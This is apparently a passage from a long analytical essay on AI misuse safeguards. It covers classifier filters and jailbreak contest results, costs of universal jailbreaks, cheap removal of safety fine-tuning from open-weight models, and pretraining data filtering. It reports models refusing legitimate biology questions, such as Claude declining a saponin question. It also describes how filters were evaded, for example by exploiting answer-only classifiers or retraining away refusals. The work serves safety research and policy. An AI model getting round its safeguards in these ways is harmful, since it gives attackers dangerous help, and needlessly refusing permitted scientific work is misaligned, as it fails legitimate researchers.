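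Supporters of model-level regulation need several further premises to get from the theorems to duties on the developer. One is that inspecting a model reveals what filters miss, but the 2025 preprint itself calls today's language models "largely uninterpretable". Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes how a company could plant a backdoor in a system it builds for a client and sell the key that activates it. If an auditor who holds the weights can't find such a backdoor, access to the weights gives less assurance than Ball and colleagues hope. A duty to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data avoids this difficulty, but only if the removal works and leaves a useful model.

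Supporters also need to show that real filters let through enough harmful help to matter, and that later barriers would not stop what the filters miss. Only testing can provide evidence for the first point, because the theorems give no error rate for any deployed system. The second is easier to show for computer intrusion, where a model's output can be the attack itself, than for a pathogen, which somebody still has to make.

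The law must then cover the models that attackers would use. Someone running an open-weight model on his own machine has no filter to defeat, so the theorems don't strengthen the case for regulating its release. That case depends on what the model can do and on the fact that nobody can recall it once it is released.

Even if all of these premises hold, they do not justify a rule that a model must never produce a certain kind of answer. Amer and colleagues recommend that policies defined by an answer's meaning or effect specify a tolerated error rate, along with the pattern of use and kind of attacker it applies to. If a legislature demanded perfection, developers could not guarantee it with either filters or safety fine-tuning.

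## How well do filters on hosted models work in practice?

Developers and outside testers measure the failure rate of real filters mainly by inviting people to break them. Anthropic has described in detail how it builds its filters and what happened when people attacked them.

### Mustard and mustard gas

In February 2025 Anthropic announced Constitutional Classifiers, the system that Cunningham and colleagues later set out to improve. The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language about what the model may discuss. For example, it permits recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Anthropic's researchers had Claude write many requests and answers, some that the rules permit and some that they forbid. They translated these examples into other languages, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and added harmless requests from a contractor. They then trained one classifier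 to check requests and another to check answers. If a new kind of attack appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples.

Anthropic tested 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without classifiers. The classifiers reduced the share that worked from 86% to 4.4%, but increased the computing required by 23.7%. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

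Human attackers, unlike machine-written attacks, can learn from failure. A prototype had already withstood an estimated 3,000 hours of attack by 183 people competing for up to $15,000, though it refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic then put an improved version online for a week and challenged the public to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days. By the end of the week, 339 people had got past at least one question and four had got past all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

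Two features of the contest helped the attackers. An automatic grader showed them at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but a provider under real attack could have fixed weaknesses as people found them.

### Checking the whole exchange, and the model's internal activity

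In the 2025 design, one classifier checked answers without the questions that prompted them, and attackers exploited this. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which checks the question and answer together. This halved the rate of serious breaches in testing but took 50% more compute than the original pair of classifiers.

To save computing time, they run a less demanding check before the more demanding one. The first check covers every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to the second. A false alarm from the first check uses a little computing time but doesn't cause a refusal, so that check can be crude and oversensitive.

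They then found a first check that takes even less computation. As a model processes text, it produces a large set of numbers at each token, called its activations. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight learned from examples and adds up the results to get a single score for how harmful the exchange looks. Because the model already computes the activations, the probe adds almost no work. For one mid-sized open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

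Each of the probe's training examples has one label for the whole exchange. Two answers can open with the same harmless paragraph even if only one goes on to give dangerous instructions, so ordinary training would teach the probe to give that opening an intermediate harm score. The researchers instead gave most weight to the points where the probe's harm scores were highest, and averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not trigger the probe.

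On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe did almost as well as a small separate classifier. The two tended to make different mistakes, so together they caught more than either did alone. In the finished system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier. The system then uses a blend of the two scores to determine whether to block.

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious breaks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
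|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage check | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Finished system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

An attack counts as a serious break here if it got answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

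The clearest gain is in the computing the filters need, which fell about fortyfold from the exchange classifier and nearly thirtyfold from the 2025 design. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts it at roughly 1% of the computing needed to run the model. Refusals fell by less than the company suggests. Anthropic ran the finished system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that it would refuse 0.05% of exchanges, which the company announced as an 87% drop from the 2025 figure of 0.38%. But the rebuilt 2025 design refused only 0.073% of real traffic, and both intermediate designs refused less than the finished one.

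The security result is encouraging but based on a small number of serious breaks. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the finished system and found one serious break and no universal jailbreak. If the system were no better than the 2025 design and each attempt were independent, 198,000 attempts would still produce at most one serious break about 12% of the time.

A jailbreak that gets past the filters may also make the model perform worse. Cunningham and colleagues studied two attacks that lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. They find this only somewhat reassuring, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that lowers performance less.

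### Ten minutes, then seven hours

Testers in Anthropic's bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version either. Experts outside the programme later found one, with substantial effort and automated tools. Someone more skilled who spends longer on the finished system may likewise find one, even though its testers did not.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, supports that expectation. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, and the answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

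However, the effort required had changed a great deal between two leading systems released six months apart, which AISI tested with requests about biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to break the earlier one with a publicly known technique. The later one took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and biology is among the most heavily defended subjects. In other subjects, AISI often found jailbreaks much more easily, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

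Seven hours of work would not stop a determined expert, but it would stop many non-experts and give the provider more failed attempts to notice. AISI argues that safeguards give defenders time to prepare. The cost of building a model with any given ability keeps falling, so someone will eventually offer that ability without safeguards.

Hosting also lets a developer fix weaknesses after release. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 because of a jailbreak, and Anthropic had dealt with it by the time the model returned on 1 July.

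### One flag in 500

Even an accurate filter raises mostly false alarms when real attacks are rare. The following calculation is an illustration, and its figures for traffic and danger are invented. Suppose a provider handles a billion exchanges a day and its filter flags 0.05% of them. Suppose also that 1,000 exchanges are truly dangerous and that the filter catches 95% of those:

- The filter flags 500,000 exchanges.
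- Of these, 950 are dangerous and 499,050 are harmless.
- Another 50 dangerous exchanges get through.

About one flag in 500 is for a real case. Catching all 1,000 real cases would hardly change that share, but cutting false alarms by nine-tenths would raise it to about one in 50.

Whether one in 500 is good enough depends on what the provider does with a flag. Blocking the flagged answer seems reasonable, because it inconveniences someone in one exchange out of 2,000 and stops nearly all the dangerous answers. Closing an account over a single flag would almost always punish an honest customer. At five minutes per flag, checking all of the day's flags would take more than 5,000 full-time reviewers, so a provider needs to use the account's history to choose which ones people review.

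The 95% is also a rate per exchange. An attacker who is refused can rephrase and try again, so the filter will stop a smaller share of attackers than of attacks.

### Who gets the false alarms

A filter that refuses only one exchange in 2,000 could still block much harmless work in biology, because most exchanges have nothing to do with biology. If virologists accounted for one exchange in 2,000, a filter that refused all their requests and no one else's would have that same rate. Measuring the burden therefore requires testing filters on harmless questions from the fields where they operate.

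Test designers increasingly score both kinds of error together. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would otherwise score highest. For biology, *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes 542 questions by 15 specialists. A model should refuse 398 of them when a member of the public asks, and answer the other 144, many of which the specialists deliberately made borderline.

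The test covered 52 models and used no jailbreaks. Refusal rates on hazardous questions ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. The harmless questions it refused were mostly close to the line between harmless and hazardous, so its rate of wrongful refusals overstates how often it would refuse an ordinary biology student.

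One hazardous theme, which Marshall and colleagues do not name, accounted for over 40% of the questions that the four strictest models answered when they should have refused. Most of the 52 models answered every question on that theme. A filter trained on a list of forbidden subjects can work very well on those subjects and still fail on one that its designers left out.

Filters also change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless questions on 29 October 2026 and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing about 99% of the hazardous ones. The change was in the blocks imposed by the system around the model. Judging by this test, the refusals that Anthropic removed had provided almost no protection.

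An earlier change to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro supports the same conclusion. Between May and July 2026, the share of hazardous questions it refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5%. By July, nearly all the refusals came from the surrounding system, which suggests that Google had added or tightened a filter. The model's answers to harmless questions barely changed. So a provider can make its filters safer without making them more annoying, at least when it starts from a low level of protection.

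Filters do frustrate people whose legitimate work is close to what the filters block. Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick describe a case in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a post on Constantinides' site, bede.im. Quick, a molecular biologist, wanted to know how saponin, a soap-like substance, bursts human cells in a patient's sample, a step that helps laboratories detect the microbes in it. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor, Opus 5, answered for $2.15, and Quick marked the answer at 75%. He gave the top mark, 85%, to answers from two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the
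 latter of which cost five cents.

This was only one question, graded by its author. Constantinides adds that Claude's filters had been erratic for some time, and that in one week Opus refused to explain a basic term in sequence analysis but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. He advises researchers in affected fields to keep a backup model. If that backup is an open-weight model on their own machines, honest scientists end up using a system with no filter or monitoring because of the provider's filter. An attacker who can also run such a model isn't denied anything by that filter.

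### Letting known biologists through

Marshall and colleagues suggest sorting knowledge into three levels of access instead of drawing one line for everyone:

| Kind of question | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|
| Narrow subjects with catastrophic potential, such as how to obtain live dangerous pathogens | Only specially vetted biosecurity experts, to test what a model can still do |
| Dual-use research, such as general methods for engineering viruses | Researchers whose identity and work the provider has verified |
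| Ordinary biology, including general questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

Anthropic's Mythos programme divides customers more simply, into organisations it has vetted and everyone else.

Such schemes are appealing because real misuse is rare, so most flags are false alarms. A question about engineering viruses is weak evidence of bad intentions if the provider already knows that the person asking engineers viruses for a living, so blocking her gains almost nothing. Taking specialists out of the public queue also raises the share of the remaining flags that are real. In the illustration, if verified researchers had caused nine-tenths of the false alarms, moving them elsewhere would raise that share from one in 500 to about one in 50 without any change to the classifier.

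Vetting can also fail. An institute can pass even though a staff member has bad intentions, and a thief can use a legitimate login. Students and small laboratories unknown to providers may struggle to qualify. Relaxing the filters also means relying more on the model's own training, which was unreliable when SecureBio tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with its classifiers off. A provider that opens the second level to researchers therefore still needs a safeguard for the first.

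### From $58 to more than $14,000

To compare developers, the research non-profit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks, several hundred thousand prompts in all, against four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reports the results and estimates how much an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each model. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

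| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | About $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | About $58 |

Jailbreaking Grok for cyberattacks alone cost $24. FAR.AI found hundreds of working jailbreaks for the two weaker models, including some built from publicly known techniques.

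The $14,000 is a lower bound set by the amount of testing, and the true cost could be slightly or enormously higher. An organised group could afford $14,000. FAR.AI also assumed an attacker who puts in little effort, and says that skilled people found ten times as many universal jailbreaks in some models. Another reason for caution is that Anthropic may already have fixed some of the weaknesses FAR.AI knows how to find, since Cunningham and colleagues thank FAR.AI for attacking versions of the company's system. The accompanying technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), accepts that passing its tests does not make a model secure, but says that failing them shows a model lacks defences its competitors already have.

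All four developers have since released newer models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, covers some of them but uses a different measure, the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In late 2026 the figures for biological weapons were 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical weapons they were 1.4%, 2.3% and 5.7%. If attempts were independent, someone attacking Astra would have about an even chance of at least one biological success in 24 tries. One success is far from a universal jailbreak, and 24 tries give the provider a chance to detect the attack, but some attempts still get past even the best filters. In Gray Swan's public contest that November, the success rate ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant of 24 models to 11.4% for the least.

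Differences in ability explain little of these gaps. When AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attack, ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation. AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much work a developer puts into them. FAR.AI reports that every weakness it found belongs to a known class, and that other developers already run defences against each class. Anthropic publicly described its defence method in early 2025, almost a year and a half before an attack costing $58 broke Grok 4.5's safeguards. A later version of Anthropic's method adds about 1% to computing costs.

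The gap between developers is therefore evidence that filters can make an attack much more expensive. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and has studied such defences for a decade, was fairly pessimistic about them until recently, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview about the leaderboard. But the gap is also evidence that leaving each company to decide how much protection to install has produced very uneven results, and these can get worse over time. SecureBio found that the share of hazardous questions refused by xAI's Grok 4.7 fell from 88.5% to about 80% within roughly a month in the autumn of 2026.

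An attacker needs only one permissive model that is capable enough for the job. In the BioTIER test, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 hazardous questions, and consulting five more models raised the total only to 388. Marshall and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct, and permissive models tend to be less capable, so strict filters on the best models still keep some capability from attackers, though less as permissive models improve.

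FAR.AI has turned its tests into a Minimal Standard, a set of known attacks that any leading model should withstand, and suggests that governments could require the models they buy to meet it. That would put pressure on companies that host weakly protected models, but it would do little about DeepSeek-V3.1, which anyone can download and run without a filter.

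## How cheaply can safety fine-tuning be removed once the weights are public?

Someone who runs a downloaded model can leave out the output filter, because it is a separate program. The safety fine-tuning is part of the weights, so they have to undo it instead, but this is cheap. In 2023 researchers did it to a model with 70 billion weights for less than $200.

The danger of an attacker using a model that answers everything depends on how good its answers are. The price of removing safety fine-tuning doesn't show this, so researchers have also tried to measure what models can do once they stop refusing.

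### Why refusals come off so easily

Safety fine-tuning leaves a model's knowledge in the weights, so someone who wants hazardous answers about virology, for example, only has to change how the model responds. The developer has already paid for the expensive training that taught it the virology.

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, the non-profit that later ran the security leaderboard, tested Meta's Llama-3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion weights. They used multiple-choice questions to measure each model's knowledge of hazardous topics with and without its safeguards. They recorded the answer to which the model gave the highest probability, even if it would have refused to reply, so that refusals would not affect the results. Removing the safeguards did not significantly change accuracy, but it raised the share of dangerous requests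 the models answered from under 5% in most cases to as much as 95%.

The same team checked whether the altered models had become worse at ordinary work. One of the two removal techniques they tried lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. The other had no material effect. Someone who holds the weights may therefore be able to remove safety fine-tuning with almost no loss of ability, whereas the two jailbreaks that Cunningham and colleagues studied greatly lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a science test.

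### Less than $200, once

Toh and Jain (2026) review the early results in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. The model whose safety training was removed for $200 was Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta had released only a few months before. Another team did the same to the 13-billion-weight version. These sums covered only computing, not the researchers' time, but they are tiny compared with the cost of building a model.

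Early studies also found that harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident. A hospital could adapt an open-weight model to summarise patient records and unintentionally make it more likely to give dangerous information about poisons. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that if such an organisation then publishes its version or offers it as a service, malicious users can exploit the weakened safeguards, which the organisation may never have noticed.

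Researchers have also removed the protections from a hosted model through its provider's fine-tuning service, as Toh and Jain note. But the provider can inspect a customer's training data, test the altered model and keep its filters running. Inspection is imperfect, because Casper and colleagues consider reliably detecting disguised harmful data an open problem. The developer has none of these defences once a model has been downloaded.

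The cost of removing a model's safeguards matters less because one person can alter the model and post it for everyone else to download free. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 Hugging Face held more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed. The site took down one that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained in November. A tag doesn't prove that the removal worked, and the count doesn't show how capable the models are or who uses them. But the count suggests that a would-be attacker without $200 or the skill to retrain a model can usually find one that someone else has altered.

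Making safety fine-tuning more expensive to remove would still help against an attacker who wants the newest model before anyone has posted an altered copy. Developers have tried to build safeguards that survive tampering, but Casper and colleagues warn that removing even a safeguard that withstands thousands of rounds of retraining may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

### Accuracy times willingness

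Dombrowski and colleagues score a model by multiplying its accuracy on hazardous topics by the share of dangerous requests it answers. Their "safety gap" is this score after someone removes the safeguards minus the score before.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that two models each answer 5% of dangerous requests as released and 95% once somebody has stripped them of their safeguards, and that the larger model knows more:

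| Invented model | Accuracy | Score as released | Score when stripped | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 | 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 | 0.45 |
| Larger | 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 | 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665 | 0.63 |

The models look almost equally safe as released, with scores only 0.01 apart, but their scores are 0.19 apart once safety fine-tuning is removed. Because removal hardly affects accuracy, the gap between a model's scores before and after removal is roughly its accuracy multiplied by the rise in its willingness. If willingness rises by a similar amount in models of every size, that gap must grow as accuracy improves.

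The real measurements followed this pattern. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest, and the safety gap grew with it. Most released versions scored below 0.05 regardless of size. The exception was a 70-billion-weight model that answered more dangerous requests than the others even with its safeguards in place. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, the only other family in the study, showed the same widening gap.

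A developer that tested only the released versions would therefore have seen little change in risk as its models became more knowledgeable. Testing only those versions appeared to be common practice in mid-2025. Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign in the public documents of Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek that these companies had tested their models with the safeguards removed.

The score is better for comparing models than for judging how dangerous any one of them is. The questions have four possible answers, so a model that guessed at random would get about a quarter of them right. If its willingness rose from 5% to 95%, its safety gap would be 0.25 × 0.9, or 0.225, although its answers would be useless. The researchers also measured accuracy and willingness on different questions, because a public set of dangerous questions with correct answers would be a hazard. They acknowledge that the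 score will be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless substitutes.

### OpenAI attacks its own model

Someone with more money could also train a model stripped of its safety fine-tuning to be better at dangerous work. OpenAI investigated this before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has skilled engineers, good equipment and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers simulated this attacker using OpenAI's own training technology.

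The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They also trained two versions to be as capable as possible, one in biology and the other in hacking. They compared the results with those of o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest hosted models. They also compared the biology results with those of open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

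| Tests | Effect of the attackers' training | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's four tests | Large gains on many | One point ahead on one test, behind on the rest | Usually level or slightly ahead |
| Biology, SecureBio's four tests | Gains overall | About level on average | About 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's R1 |
| Hacking competitions | Slight gain, within the margin of error | Behind | No comparison |
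| Simulated networks | None | Both at zero without hints | No comparison |

The biology results show that refusals can hide much of a model's ability. On one set of written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer, while the retrained version scored above the baseline for human experts. The retrained version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and letting the model use a web browser. Removing refusals, the cheaper of the attacker's two steps, therefore accounted for much of the attacker's potential gain.

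The released model never refused hacking tasks, so the attacker had no refusals to remove. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly, misusing its tools or giving up too early, and extra training on hacking did little to fix those. Repeated attempts would have helped, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional-level challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws on his own computer might be able to tolerate that many failures, but one trying to remain unnoticed on another organisation's network probably could not.

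OpenAI gave two main reasons for releasing the models. First, the most dangerous version its staff could make remained below the company's "High" capability level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI had already placed o3 below that level. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that OpenAI's internal safety advisers reviewed the tests and agreed. Second, on most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss, so the marginal risk seemed small.

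OpenAI was judging its own product, although SecureBio ran part of the biology testing. OpenAI did not give its competitors' models the same hostile training, which made gpt-oss look worse than it might have in an equal comparison. But Wallace and colleagues may have underestimated the danger, because they had limited specialist training material, used fairly simple tools and did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had removed from the pretraining data. They warned that small increases in risk could add up over successive releases.

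The design was still clearly better than counting refusals, because it tested the model that an attacker could make. That model is the relevant one when nobody can take back the weights.

### Sixteen months of progress

OpenAI's reassuring result applied to one model in the summer of 2025. By December 2026 the best open-weight models had overtaken hosted models far stronger than o3, at least in ordinary computer work. Amazon (2026) reported that its open-weight model Ergo completed 65% of a private set of software tasks, compared with 55% for the hosted GPT-5.5, from the spring, and 81% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. On a public test of scientific computing, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 36%, compared with 6% for GPT-5.5 and 68% for GPT-6 Astra.

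Amazon has a product to promote, and none of these tests measured hazardous knowledge, so they don't show that Kimi or Ergo matches GPT-5.5 in virology. But an early version of GPT-5.5 without biological filtering beat all of SecureBio's expert scores on knowledge tests. If open-weight models are now anywhere near it in biology, a developer can no longer assume that a model stripped of its safety fine-tuning would fall below OpenAI's "High" level.

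AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares hacking ability more directly. It found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well as the best hosted models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. On a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 for the first 11 of 32 steps and then stalled. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

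In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. With the same lag, open-weight models would reach that level between August and November 2026, though AISI cautions that it cannot predict from its measurements whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

Safeguards barely affected AISI's tests. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI still completed the evaluation. The cost of removing refusals matters little if a model seldom refuses. AISI also estimated that a full-length attempt on the simulated network cost $1.19 with V4-Pro and $46 with GLM-5.2 at the developers' advertised prices, compared with about $85 for either of the Anthropic models.

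Few developers have published a worst-case test like OpenAI's. Casper and colleagues knew of none for any other leading open-weight model. The American company Thinking Machines has since described one for its 2026 models Inkling and Inkling Small in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company accepts that refusals are not a durable safeguard once people can alter a model, and it fine-tuned hostile variants to assess the risk. It also hired outside testers, including FAR.AI for weapons and hacking.

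Those testers concluded either that the models added no meaningful real-world risk beyond existing open-weight models or, where relevant, that their safeguards were not meaningfully weaker. The first conclusion is useful, but the open-weight models used for comparison become more capable every few months. The second offers little reassurance about deliberate misuse, for the reason Thinking Machines itself gives. Two models whose safeguards are equally easy to remove can still differ greatly in what they can do without them.

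### What stripped models answer

Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, tested how 27 models responded to almost 2,500 requests based on the ways terrorists might use AI (*AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*, 2026). Each request was a single question, with no jailbreak or follow-up. Two of the models were open-weight versions from which somebody had removed the safeguards, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

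Many of the ordinary models also did badly. Across the whole test, only 57% of responses were full refusals. Another 15% began by refusing but then supplied the content. The testers judged that about a third of all responses gave usable help beyond what a person could easily find by searching the web. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the testers presented the same technical request as research.

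Refusal rates also varied by subject. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those involving knives and other edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or obtaining firearms. On the last three subjects, removing the safety fine-tuning helps an attacker much less than the figures of 89% and 100% suggest, because the released model would often have answered anyway. Removal makes more difference on subjects such as explosives.

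Anthropic's hosted Claude and the open-weight Falcon3 ranked safest, and Tech Against Terrorism concluded that openness did not separate safer models from less safe ones. That is true of the models as their developers released them, but anyone who has downloaded Falcon3 can still remove its safety fine-tuning.

The benchmark used only English and covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on Tech Against Terrorism's list. Two stripped models are too few to represent the thousands in circulation. The organisation regards its figures as a minimum, since a real user could keep asking after a refusal. This is reasonable for ordinary models, but persistence cannot raise the rate for a model that already complies with every request. The quality of such a model's answers remains uncertain.

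### From a willing model to an attack

A model that no longer refuses requests may still give wrong answers, and someone who gets a correct answer may be unable to use it. In the 2025 laboratory trial, novices used models without safety classifiers and still struggled with tasks that required practised manual skill. None of the removal studies compared the laboratory performance of people using a model with its safety fine-tuning removed to that of a group using an intact model. Their results show what an attacker can get a model to write, but not how many more attacks would succeed.

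The tests also simplify how people use models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that automated tests poorly represent misuse in which a person goes back and forth with the model over time. They may understate what a patient expert can get out of a model, or overstate the help to a beginner, who may follow a wrong answer that an automatic grader marked as helpful. For hacking, simulated networks are more realistic, but the ones AISI used for its comparison had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

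Some harm from altered models is already well documented. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. These images are harmful in themselves, so the maker needs no laboratory, materials or further skill to cause harm.

The record for violent attacks is harder to interpret. Tech Against Terrorism counts more than 30 public cases in which AI gave practical help with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. It links them to more than 70 deaths and at least 11 AI tools. The count doesn't show that the attacks would have failed without AI, or how many attackers used a model with its safety fine-tuning removed. Any public count may also understate such use, because investigators may learn of it only if they recover the attacker's computer.

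## Can safeguards be built into the weights so that they survive release?

A safeguard more durable than safety fine-tuning would have to make hazardous knowledge harder to recover from the model, or keep the model from learning it. Researchers have tried three ways of doing this.

In tamper-resistant training, the developer retrains a copy of the model as a misuser might, adjusts the original so that the same retraining would achieve less, and repeats this many times. Unlearning takes place after pretraining and targets a single subject, such as dangerous virology. The developer trains the model to perform badly on texts about that subject, often by scrambling the internal activity those texts produce, while preserving its performance on everything else. Pretraining data filtering, the third method, keeps the hazardous texts out of the training data.

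Casper and colleagues note that independent tests have found tamper-resistant training and unlearning much weaker than first reported. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, unlearning tends to obscure hazardous knowledge without removing it. Filtering pretraining data has held up better, though how much better depends on whether one measures in training steps or dollars.

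### Leaving out the hazardous biology

*Deep Ignorance*, the 2025 study that traced hazardous knowledge to the training data, also tested how long a model lacking that knowledge takes to acquire it when someone tries to teach it. O'Brien and colleagues, from AISI and the non-profit research group EleutherAI, trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of text. Comparable public studies at the time had used models with fewer than 2 billion weights.

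To find the texts to remove, the researchers searched every document for terms from a specialist word list. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged. A small classifier could then judge the rest and return the harmless ones to the training data. The process took less than 1% as much computation as training the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded everything the word search flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.4% in a shorter final part.

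A model could score 46% on the existing proxy questions for hazardous knowledge by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a harder format that required rating each answer separately, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. They showed no measurable loss in common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

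An unlearning-style safeguard added to an ordinary model seemed about as effective as filtering the training data until the researchers tried to undo it by retraining the model. Each step of retraining adjusts the weights slightly after the model has processed a batch of examples. The models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much retraining as safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. Further training on harmless data quickly weakened the unlearning-style safeguard but did not restore the missing knowledge in the models trained on filtered data.

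O'Brien and colleagues tested what happens when the information comes with the question. They wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily after reading the summary of a particular scientific paper. Models trained on filtered data did well when given the summary. Adding the unlearning-style safeguard also prevented this, but no combination of safeguards they tried held up when a model was both retrained and given the information.

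They point out that a person who can find the right paper with a search tool could read it without the model, so the model may add little. This argument is more convincing for a trained biologist than for a novice, who may need the model to explain the paper. Casper and colleagues also suggest that a model ignorant of a field may be worse at searching it, as people are, though nobody had tested this in large models when they wrote.

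The technique also seems to suit some dangers better than others. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and sometimes got models that were easier to push into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, so removing those removes the facts, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with crime from almost anywhere. For hacking, Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether a developer can withhold the knowledge used in attacks without also withholding what defenders need.

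### Finer screening and larger models

Filtering whole documents out of training data is imprecise, because a harmless article may contain one dangerous paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents had a far smaller effect, equivalent to training an ordinary model with about 1/30 of the computation. The models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on two medical exams, and they could still learn to refuse medical questions.

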